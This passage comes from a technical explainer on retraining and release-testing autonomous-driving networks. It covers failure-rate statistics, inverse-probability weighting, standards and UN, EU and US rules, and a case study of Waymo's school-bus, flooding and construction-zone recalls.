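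The choice of test scenes can't explain the main result. The scenes were chosen because baseline planners were likely to fail on them, so almost any other planner might do better by luck, but the planners trained on recorded scenes had the same advantage and didn't improve. A stronger objection is that the planner was trained in the same simulator later used to test it, even if the scenes were different. The simulator's images get worse when the car strays far from the recorded path, and its pedestrians and cyclists behave less realistically than its cars.

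*World Engine* estimates that matching the gain with ordinary recordings would take roughly 10 to 14 times as much data. The planner beat one trained on twice as many scenes, but the researchers took measurements only up to 103,000 scenes and extrapolated well beyond that to get the larger figures.

They then applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which, according to the paper, is in more than a million cars. The base model had been trained on over 80,000 hours of driving by test cars and customers. In Huawei's own simulator, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% across 643 test cases. Across another 1,206 cases, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% and collisions at junctions by 24.1%. Across 10,986 common cases, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and with static ones by 20.0%, so these totals show no sign of forgetting. On the project's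 website, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the 45.5% as the drop in collisions generally, but it applies only to the cut-in cases. Percentages also don't show how many collisions there were, and a fall from eleven to six would be a drop of 45.5%.

The retrained model also drove about 200 km in Shanghai without an intervention, while the base model needed one. This is very weak evidence, because even if the base model averaged one intervention per 200 km, it would complete a test of that length without any 37% of the time. The test used a development vehicle, and customers' cars only supplied recordings. The result also comes from a single round of retraining. Further rounds tended to destabilise the small nuPlan planner, probably because it had too little capacity to absorb the corrections without disturbing what it had already learned.

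*DriveFoundry* describes a loop with many rounds, but its main results compare finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of retraining. Xiaomi's larger model was at fault in a close encounter in 5.4% of 1,607 simulated scenarios, against 5.7% for a much larger NVIDIA model, which made slightly more progress. The road test showed that the system can run in a car ten times a second.

In a smaller experiment close to the van problem, the researchers gave two versions of the model 20,000 new training samples each, half of them positive and half negative. They tested both on 200 deliberately confusing clips of stationary vehicles, where the model had to tell a disabled vehicle it should drive around from a queue it should wait in. The version that learned only to perceive and act passed 45.5% of the clips, while the version that also learned from labels explaining why each decision was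 right passed 73.5%. Since both had the same number of new samples, the difference came from what the labels contained and how the model used them. The test scored planned paths in open loop.

### Retraining end-to-end systems

Tesla, Huawei and others now train end-to-end networks, so a round of retraining can change perception and planning at once. If the network has no perception output, the contract has to cover the whole car, for example by requiring it to stop short of a stationary vehicle in at least 99.9% of approaches. Some networks also produce auxiliary outputs alongside the path, and engineers can state a contract for those. The nuPlan planner in *World Engine* has such outputs for tracked objects and the map, and Xiaomi's model can report objects, road geometry and depth. A guarantee on these outputs helps engineers find faults, but it doesn't guarantee how the car drives. The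 nuPlan planner computes its path from the network's internal features, not from the reported objects, so it could report the van correctly and still plan a path through it. Xiaomi's model starts each decision on a fast route that skips the perception outputs and computes them only if it estimates that the extra computation is worthwhile, so a contract about reported vans can't be checked on the fast route.

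## Testing a retrained model before release

A retrained network does better on the new clips, but its behavior may have changed in any other situation. Release testing is the company's last chance to find those changes before the whole fleet gets the update. It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, because a network that fails on stored recordings doesn't need to be tested in a simulator, on a test track or with a safety driver.

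### Past failures and replayed logs

Tesla turns wrong predictions into fixed unit tests, which should run first in the release gate. Ullrich and colleagues place them after retraining and before the network returns to shadow mode. For the van in low sun, such a test would replay the clip and pass the network if it detected the van by 80 m with a position error of at most 0.5 m. This tests only the perception module.

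A unit test shows whether an old error has come back. If the network has trained on the test clip, passing is weak evidence that it will perceive other vans correctly, so engineers should keep test clips and any other recordings of the same van out of training.

Comparing the new network's score with the old one's can also mislead. The old network scores zero on these clips because engineers chose them from its failures. If engineers retrained it on its old data from a different random starting point, it would probably pass some of the clips by luck. Comparing the new network with that retrained copy is a fairer way to measure what the new clips contributed.

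The next step is to replay longer recordings. Motional compares the paths its cars predicted for other road users with the paths that offline software reconstructed later. It stores the errors in distance and heading so that engineers can search for them. The company argues that uneventful recordings, such as those of an empty highway, won't help catch a regression, which is something the old version did well and the new one does badly.

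Engineers can replay a log through perception alone or through all the driving software. Running the full software can catch a planner that starts braking for shadows because retraining has inflated perception's confidence scores. But the planner's choices don't move the recorded car, so this test has the same limits as shadow mode.

### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose the network gets through every encounter in a replay test. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

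> (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. A clean run of 3,000 encounters therefore supports a failure rate of at most 0.1%, as the van contract requires. If the network fails during the test, it needs more encounters to support the same claim:

| Failures in the test | Encounters needed to support 99.9% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
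| 4 | 9,200 |

The shortest test, which requires 3,000 encounters without a failure, also rejects many good networks. A network that fails in 0.02% of encounters, a fifth of the rate the contract allows, has only a 55% chance of passing. If the test instead uses 10,000 encounters and allows up to four failures, that network's chance of passing rises to 95%.

The test is much harder to pass if the contract is read as applying to every condition separately. If the engineers list 20 conditions and require 3,000 encounters without a failure in each, the same good network would fail about 12 times in the 60,000 encounters, and its chance of passing in all 20 conditions is about six in a million. Testing 10,000 encounters per condition, with up to four failures allowed in each, raises that chance to about one in three. To claim that its network meets the contract in every condition, a company needs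 hundreds of thousands of labelled encounters or a much better network.

The encounters must also be independent and representative. If 3,000 clips show only 300 different vans, and the network detects a given van in all ten of its clips or in none, the test amounts to 300 trials. If the network misses none, the test then supports a detection rate of 99%, not 99.9%. Clips from one sunny city, even if they are independent, provide little evidence of how the network will perform in winter elsewhere.

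All this evidence belongs to one set of weights. A retrained network has different weights, so it needs its own evidence unless the engineers have an argument for carrying the old results over. For the part of the contract about detecting the van by 80 m, one such argument compares the two networks directly. The new network can miss a van only if the old one missed it too or if the miss is new:

> new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of new misses

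Suppose the old network detected the van in time in all of 7,400 random encounters. The engineers run both networks on 7,400 new encounters, and the new network detects every van that the old one does. The old network's failure rate and the rate at which the new network misses vans that the old one detects are then each below 0.05% with 97.5% confidence. The new network's failure rate is at most the sum of these two rates, so it is below 0.1% with at least 95% confidence. This method takes more driving than testing the new network from scratch but far less labelling, because people have to check only the encounters where the old network reported a van and the new one didn't. The argument doesn't hold if the operating distribution has changed since the old network's test, for example because the latest planner brakes later.

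### Test sets built by triggers

Most of a company's clips come from triggers, so the collection doesn't represent ordinary driving. Suppose the fleet encounters stopped vehicles a million times, and the released network fails in 1,000 of those encounters. Assume for now that every failure sets off a trigger. If the cars upload each failure with probability 0.9 and each ordinary encounter with probability 0.001, a failure is 900 times as likely to be uploaded as an ordinary encounter.

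| Released network | On the road | Uploaded | Weight per clip | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1,000 | 900 | 1/0.9 | 1,000 |
| Succeeded | 999,000 | 999 | 1/0.001 | 999,000 |

The network failed in 47% of the uploaded clips but in only 0.1% of encounters on the road. To recover the true rate, engineers use inverse-probability weighting, which divides each clip's count by its probability of being uploaded. An ordinary clip then counts as 1,000 encounters, and a clip of a failure counts as 1.1.

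The correction can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose the retrained network fails on 90 of the 900 old failures and on two of the 999 ordinary clips. Its raw count is 92 failures, about a tenth of the released network's 900. But the two ordinary clips represent 2,000 encounters and the 90 old failures represent only 100, so its estimated rate is 2,100 failures per million encounters, about twice that of the released network.

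That estimate depends almost entirely on two clips. The 95% interval for their contribution runs from about 240 to 7,200 failures per million, which is too wide to tell whether the new network is better or worse. More random clips would settle the question. If the cars had uploaded 2% of ordinary encounters and the new network had failed on them at the same rate, the interval would have been roughly 1,400 to 2,700.

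The upload probability can depend only on information available in the car at the time, such as whether a trigger fired. That information doesn't include whether the network failed, so a silent miss has the same 0.001 chance of being uploaded as an ordinary moment. If a million encounters include 500 silent misses, there is a 61% chance that none is uploaded, in which case the weighted estimate will omit them all. Limits such as one upload per half-hour also change the probabilities, so the car must log when they were in force.

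Weighting can't correct for a case with an upload probability of zero. If owners' privacy settings block all recording near their homes, there are no clips from those streets to weight. The company has to test there with its own cars or leave those streets out of the claim.

### Reusing a test set

A random test set loses value as a company reuses it for successive releases. If 20 candidate networks each fail in 0.1% of encounters, each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. The chance that at least one of them does so is 64%, assuming their failures are unrelated. A company that keeps submitting candidates until one passes will therefore probably get a pass by luck.

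This kind of reuse is easy to correct for if the test team tells the developers only whether each candidate passed. About 6,000 encounters are enough to keep the original confidence across 20 attempts, and 7,600 are enough for 100.

No such formula helps once the developers look at the failures. They will collect similar clips and train on them, as a data engine is meant to do. After a few rounds, the network may handle the tested vans very well and other vans no better than before. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual precaution, which is to use separate examples for training, for choosing among models and for the final test. The final test stays separate only as long as nobody uses it to guide development.

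Motional continually tests its whole software on its collections of problem scenes. This is a sensible way to catch regressions, but a rising score on those scenes doesn't measure the failure rate on the road. To estimate that rate, a large fleet can draw a fresh random sample of its driving for each release and move the old sample into the training data. The main expense is labelling each new sample.

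### Simulation, test track and supervised driving

In simulation, the new software's decisions affect what happens next. Motional runs many simulated miles for every mile its cars drive on public roads, to look for regressions before it puts a new model in a car. Its engineers choose the scenarios with the same attribute searches they use to find training clips.

A simulator that gives the driving software a finished list of objects tests prediction and planning but not perception. A simulator that renders camera images and laser returns can test the whole driving system, but it requires much more computing power.

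Engineers can also make the object list as bad as the perception contract allows, with the van first appearing at 80 m and half a metre out of place. If the car stops safely in every such run, that supports those limits. Separate tests then have to show that perception meets them.

The network may behave differently on rendered images than on real ones. A simulated low sun might lack the streaks that a dirty windscreen produces, so the network could detect every simulated van but miss real ones. Engineers can check this by driving a scenario on a test track, rebuilding it in the simulator and comparing the distances at which the network first detects the van in each.

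A track run tests the whole car, including its brakes and tyres, but track testing is far too slow for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%. If the sun is low enough for 40 minutes a day and each run takes four minutes, a team gets ten runs a day and would need 300 clear days for 3,000 runs. Track time is better used to measure quantities that a simulator may get wrong, such as the delay between detecting the van and braking.

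Supervised driving tests the whole system on public roads, in real traffic and weather, with a person ready to take over. When that person takes over, testers can't see what the car would have done. For its published safety data on 6.1 million supervised miles and 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix, mostly in 2019, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeovers. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts Waymo counted, 29 occurred only in simulation. Leaving those out would have made the cars look much safer than they were, although the simulated count depends on how well the simulator models the other drivers.

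### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout sends the update to a small part of the fleet first. Ullrich and colleagues explain that Waymo treats its safety measures as predictions until deployment, then compares them with performance on the road. The company sets acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service.

Suppose a company has a million cars, each of which meets one stopped vehicle a month. Sending the update to 1% of them produces about 3,000 encounters in nine days, all with the new system driving, which shadow mode couldn't provide. If the company picks the cars at random, it can compare the updated cars with those still running the old version in the same weeks and weather. Employees or volunteers are easier to recruit, but they may live in different places and drive more attentively than other owners.

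Nine days is far too short to measure the rate of serious crashes. If one happens every ten million miles and the 10,000 updated cars each drive 30 miles a day, they would have to drive about 30 million miles, or 100 days, without a serious crash to show that the new version is no worse. A short first stage can reveal a large rise in hard braking or takeovers, but not a modest rise in crashes.

When driving software needs a driver to supervise it, as Tesla's driver assistance does, customers supervise the new version during a rollout. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta about a day after releasing it, because some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. In its recall report to NHTSA, which covered 11,704 cars, Tesla attributed the fault to a communication failure between two chips in the car's computer, which disturbed the timing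 of the perception networks and made them give wrong speeds for other vehicles. Replaying logs on a server would probably have missed this fault, because it was not in the networks' weights.

Rolling back a bad update limits the damage but also restores the errors that the update fixed. Engineers also have to roll back interdependent modules together. Otherwise perception and planning may use different definitions of what a box includes, as in the side-mirror example.

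### Standards and rules on updates

Companies can use three voluntary standards to argue that a release is safe. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as when a working camera and network miss a van in glare. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The goal is to reduce both known and unknown hazards. Its guidance also covers the period after release, when the manufacturer has to watch for unforeseen hazards.

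ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it. Abbaspour and colleagues turn its dataset requirements into measurable limits and trace each limit back to a safety requirement. For the van, one such limit could be that the test set must include at least a certain number of different stopped vehicles in low sun.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. It sets no pass mark such as 99.9%. When the software changes or field data contradict an assumption, the company must identify and update the affected parts of the argument. This helps it decide systematically which old evidence still applies, though the quality of that decision depends on the company and its assessors.

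In many countries outside the United States, manufacturers need government approval for a type of vehicle before they can sell it, and much of the regulation on updates comes from the United Nations. A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, treats each retrained model as a new version of the system. The manufacturer must validate, verify and assess it again, then release it under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates. Draft guidance on that regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), covers how manufacturers assess whether an update affects a car's compliance, document the change and protect the update during delivery.

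The UN forum for vehicle rules approved much broader rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require an audited safety management system, credible simulation tools, continuous monitoring after deployment and performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver. That standard applies to the whole driving system, so meeting it does not establish a contract for perception.

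The rules come as two instruments. Countries put Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into effect through their own laws. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it will not take effect before 2027. The official treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

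Driver assistance falls outside this framework, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. A separate UN regulation on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, has sections on monitoring, validation, software identification and changes to an approved vehicle.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to report data from cars in service and defines an identification number for the software that matters to the approval. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. This overall level resembles an average, so good performance at midday could offset failures in low sun. However, the regulation also lists low sunlight glaring into cameras as an example of a critical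 scenario, and manufacturers must address critical scenarios in their safety evidence.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. In July it listed possible topics, including safety cases, testing methods and improvements after deployment. It is taking comments until at least July 2027.

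The UN has left some of the hardest questions about retraining to a second phase of work, with draft proposals due by January 2029. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the topics include "system updates and thresholds", which presumably means deciding how large a change needs a new assessment. Japan has proposed a review of end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to reproduce or to trace after an accident. The UK has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements.

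The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a manufacturer manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that authorities don't have to re-approve each model update. This would suit a company that retrains often, and an audit might reveal an overused test set or missing upload probabilities. But a sound process can still produce a network that misses vans in low sun, so the company would also need test results for each new set of weights.

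## Waymo's school-bus failures and other fixes checked after release

In autumn 2025, a new software release made some of Waymo's driverless taxis drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo found one cause and sent out a fix, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. The case is well documented because manufacturers file a public report when they recall a product in the United States, even if the recall is only a software update.

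A school bus that is loading or unloading flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a stop sign attached to its left side. All 50 states require drivers to stop for it, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Texas law also requires them to remain stopped.

### The August 2025 release

Waymo explained the failures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. Its driving software was already designed to move the car if it appeared to be blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the red lights were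 flashing or the stop arm was out.

This was a contract failure between prediction and planning. The planner's old feature was safe only under an assumption such as this one:

If the software predicts that a school bus is waiting for the car to move, the bus has finished loading and turned off its red lights.

The wording is illustrative, and Waymo hasn't published what the new method predicted. The predictions may have been wrong about stopped buses, or they may have been accurate, since a driver who has stopped for children intends to drive on soon. The planner would then have wrongly treated that intention as a reason to clear the way. In that case, the prediction system could score better on its own tests and still cause the planner to break the law. Replaying recorded bus stops through the full software would probably have exposed the problem, because the new planner would have started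 driving at a point where the car in the recording stayed still.

The affected cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so they had apparently detected it, and this was not a documented failure of perception retraining. The change to prediction may have been a retrained network, a new network design or hand-written code, and the public records don't show how much retraining it involved, if any. The case matters for data engines because retraining a prediction network can change its outputs in the same way, and the planner's assumption fails whatever caused the change.

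### From the first known event to the hotfix

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo identified the event through its field monitoring, although police hadn't issued a traffic ticket. The company later determined that this was the first known case of the new behaviour.

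Waymo's engineers found the conflict with the priority-vehicle feature in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which the company's cars passed buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The monitoring found a dangerous behaviour before anyone was hurt, and Waymo reports no related collisions. Still, 56 days passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered around 16 million miles in that time.

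NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of a media report about an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car approached a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus while students were getting off. It is unclear from the public records whether this was the event that Waymo's monitoring found. The car in that event was described as slowing to 5 mph, while the car in Atlanta was described as stopping at first.

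A small first stage of the rollout would probably have missed the problem. Waymo said in a statement that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the figure is 3,000, they had about 27,000 encounters in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, or one per 2,250 encounters. A first stage with 5% of the cars over three weeks would have included 450 encounters, with an 18% chance of at least one such citation. The chance of a violation would have been higher, because many violations never lead to a citation.

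A contract that requires correct behaviour in 99.9% of encounters might not have revealed the problem either, because it would allow 27 failures in 27,000 encounters, more than twice the number of citations. Waymo noticed the problem because it looked for a rise in the failure rate, which can reveal a regression even when the total is still below a fixed limit.

After the hotfix, the need to avoid blocking another vehicle no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is a stronger repair than correcting the predictions, because the car should now wait whatever it predicts the bus will do, so the next change to prediction shouldn't bring back the same fault. But the rule helps only if the car recognises that the signals are active.

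On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the hotfix, so the recall brought no new software. The recall report describes only one repair, though some later accounts treat the November update and the December recall as separate repairs.

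### Violations after the fix

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software flags possible violations, staff at the camera company review the footage, and school district police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner. Other cities may have had as many violations without recording them. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depended on somebody seeing the violation happen.

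The Austin district had counted 19 violations when it wrote to Waymo on 20 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the hotfix because the rollout continued until 17 November, and some cars may still have had the old software. Investigators need to know which version each car was running to interpret the incidents, and NHTSA requested this information from Waymo in December.

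That can't explain the later violations. The district had reported a 20th citation by 1 December. Four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, brought its total to 24, and another followed on 14 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate manufacturers.

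Waymo meanwhile collected data with the school district. In early December, it tested two cars for four hours in a district parking lot with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said the work covered "various light patterns and conditions", according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying*. This resembles the collection step of a data engine, but Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it retrained a network on the recordings.

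The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, complained that Waymo had another two or three violations after the session. These don't show that the data were useless, because labelling, retraining and testing take time, and the cars involved in the December violations probably ran software that hadn't yet been updated using the recordings.

### The remote agent's answer

The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law required.

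Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, without a crash.

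The priority rule from the hotfix couldn't prevent this because it applies only when the system has classified the bus's signals as active, and the agent had answered that they weren't. In effect, the remote agent is another module, implicitly expected to answer correctly if the images are clear enough. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the car needed to request help, what the agent could see, or how long the agent had to answer.

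School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The NTSB has established that the agent gave the wrong answer, but it is still investigating the probable cause. That could include the system's design, which let a single wrong answer send a correctly stopped car past the bus. It might be safer to have a second agent check any answer that would release the car, though this would also make the car wait longer in ordinary traffic.

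### Causes that the hotfix did not remove

Several details suggest that Waymo's cars were passing buses for other reasons even before the hotfix. By 1 December, the Austin district had counted 20 citations, while Waymo linked only 12 to the defect. Hafezizadeh said that some cars treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign, while others didn't stop at all. Only the first behavior fits the recall report's description. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations "since May 2025". If the first was in May, it came before the August release. The October analysis also found an increase in such events, which implies that some had happened earlier.

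Perception is one possible cause. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car in the Atlanta event had approached from an angle where it couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign. More training data may help a network recognise a stopped school bus from other clues, such as its front crossing arm or children walking beside it. But labelling and retraining can't reveal hidden lights, so the planner would need a rule for buses whose signals the car can't see, such as waiting until it has a better view.

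The known and suspected causes are in different parts of the system:

| Cause | Where it arises | Effect of the November update |
|---|---|---|
| Car moves to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Between prediction and planning | The new priority rule addresses it directly |
| Car can't see or doesn't recognise the signals | Perception, or planning when the view is blocked | Unclear, since Waymo doesn't describe the update's "other enhancements" |
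| Remote agent wrongly reports that the signals are off | Between remote assistance and planning | No documented safeguard |

A fix can therefore work perfectly on its own target while the cars continue to break the rule. If each failure has only one of these causes, the total is

> failures = wrongful moves for priority vehicles + unrecognised signals + (questions to agents × share of wrong answers)

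Suppose that in 10,000 encounters, the priority-vehicle feature causes six failures and unrecognised signals cause one. The cars also send 100 questions to agents, who get 1% of them wrong, causing one more failure. A hotfix that fully corrected the priority-vehicle feature would remove six of the eight failures and leave two.

The hotfix could also increase the number of failures caused by agents' wrong answers. A car that would once have driven off now waits, which gives it more time to become unsure and ask an agent. If the number of questions rose from 100 to 300, agents would give three wrong answers and the total would be four failures, so the update would have halved the failure rate instead of cutting it by three-quarters. This would be a closed-loop shift, because the new driving behaviour changed how often agents faced the question. No public record shows that this happened at Waymo,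 but testing only the priority rule couldn't rule it out.

NHTSA has asked for much of the evidence needed to separate these causes. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requests video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. It also requests details of any remote assistance, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and an explanation of how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses. With those recordings, an investigator could see whether the car had recognised the bus, how it predicted the bus would move, and why it drove on.

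### The recall query

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate and to identify the causes of the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's opening summary: "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed.

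The number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The blog, which isn't an established news source, says it read the agency's summary in full and that the summary also lists eight citations from the Austin district. The district's public count can't explain the majority NHTSA found, since 19 of the district's roughly 26 known violations happened by 20 November 2025. NHTSA probably relied heavily on incidents that Waymo reported to it, which would include many that no bus camera recorded.

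The rate of incidents may have fallen even if most of them happened after the fix. If there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 60 in the 27 weeks after it, 60% would have happened afterwards, but the weekly rate would have halved. Waymo's cars may also have driven more miles in the later period, and the company may have looked for incidents more carefully once it was under investigation. But halving the rate may not be enough for a recall remedy that was supposed to correct the defect.

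Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If true, this is fairly strong evidence of improvement in Austin. The district recorded at least six violations in the roughly 14 school weeks between the end of the hotfix rollout and 25 March. At that rate, it would have recorded eight or nine more in the roughly 20 school weeks from then until early November. Recording none would be very unlikely by chance if the cameras, police reviews and number of Waymo cars near buses had stayed the same.

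But the claim comes from Waymo and covers only citations, which are seldom issued for passing a school bus in cities without bus cameras. The November hotfix also can't explain the improvement, because the violations from December to March happened with it installed. Later software, better instructions for remote agents or changes to routes could each have contributed, and Waymo hasn't said which did.

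It is also unclear how the cars compare with human drivers. In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). Koopman, a safety researcher, thinks they were dramatically worse, perhaps by a factor of ten, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. By January, Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.34% of them. If Waymo's cars accounted for 0.34% of all encounters with stopped buses, they would be on a par with other drivers, but at 0.034% they would be ten times worse. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car met a stopped school bus, but neither has published the answer.

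The district's police also compared Waymo with human drivers, about 98% of whom didn't receive a second citation after being cited in the first semester. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since the same software drives its whole fleet and encounters far more buses than any one person does. But a ticket can change how a driver behaves from the next day, while Waymo's cars all repeat a mistake until engineers find and remove its causes.

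### Restricting where the cars drive

In its November letter, the Austin district asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This pause would have stopped the violations even if their causes were unknown, but Waymo refused. It believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

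In 2026, Waymo used restrictions of this kind for two other defects. On 20 April, an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault was in planning, since perception had detected the water. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles and was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged the recall in May.

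In terms of the contract (A, G), Waymo narrowed the assumption A instead of restoring the guarantee G. The car was less likely to meet flood water but no better at responding to it. The restriction took hours, compared with 56 days for the school-bus hotfix. But it works only if the company can tell where floods are likely. A blocked drain can flood a road that the weather controls left open, and a car there would still have the defect.

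The second case involved road works on freeways. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. As with the school buses, the first measures didn't cover every cause. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

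Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing a software fix on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down is a useful safeguard because the software doesn't have to be certain that the car is in a construction zone. Waymo also enabled remote agents to give more help to a car that has entered a construction zone, so the quality of their answers matters more.

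Unlike the school-bus defect, neither defect was a regression from a single release. Both recalls cover software going back to March 2022. These gaps may have existed for years before Waymo decided they required a recall, so comparing a new release with the previous one wouldn't have revealed them.

The case for restricting operation in Austin depends on the missing comparison with human drivers. If Waymo's cars passed fewer stopped buses than people did, taking them off the road would have moved some passengers into cars more likely to break the law. If Koopman's estimate is closer to the truth, the restriction would have protected children while Waymo looked for the remaining causes. It would also have been expensive, since the requested hours total more than eight a day and include both rush hours. Koopman suggests cheaper measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding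 school buses by using the online apps that track them.

Keeping cars off flooded roads also stops them from recording new clips of those roads, so the company has to get training and test examples from old recordings, simulation or supervised test cars. The fleet's overall failure rate may fall as soon as the restriction starts, but that isn't evidence that the software is ready to drive on flooded roads again.

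## Whether repeated rounds of retraining converge

Each round of a data engine is meant to leave fewer errors for the next one to find. The loop converges if the network's error rate settles over successive rounds, ideally at a low level. Convergence would be reasonable to expect if the cars always met the same mix of situations, because engineers would be working through a fixed list. But that mix keeps changing, and retraining handles some causes of change better than others.

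### Three reasons the data changes

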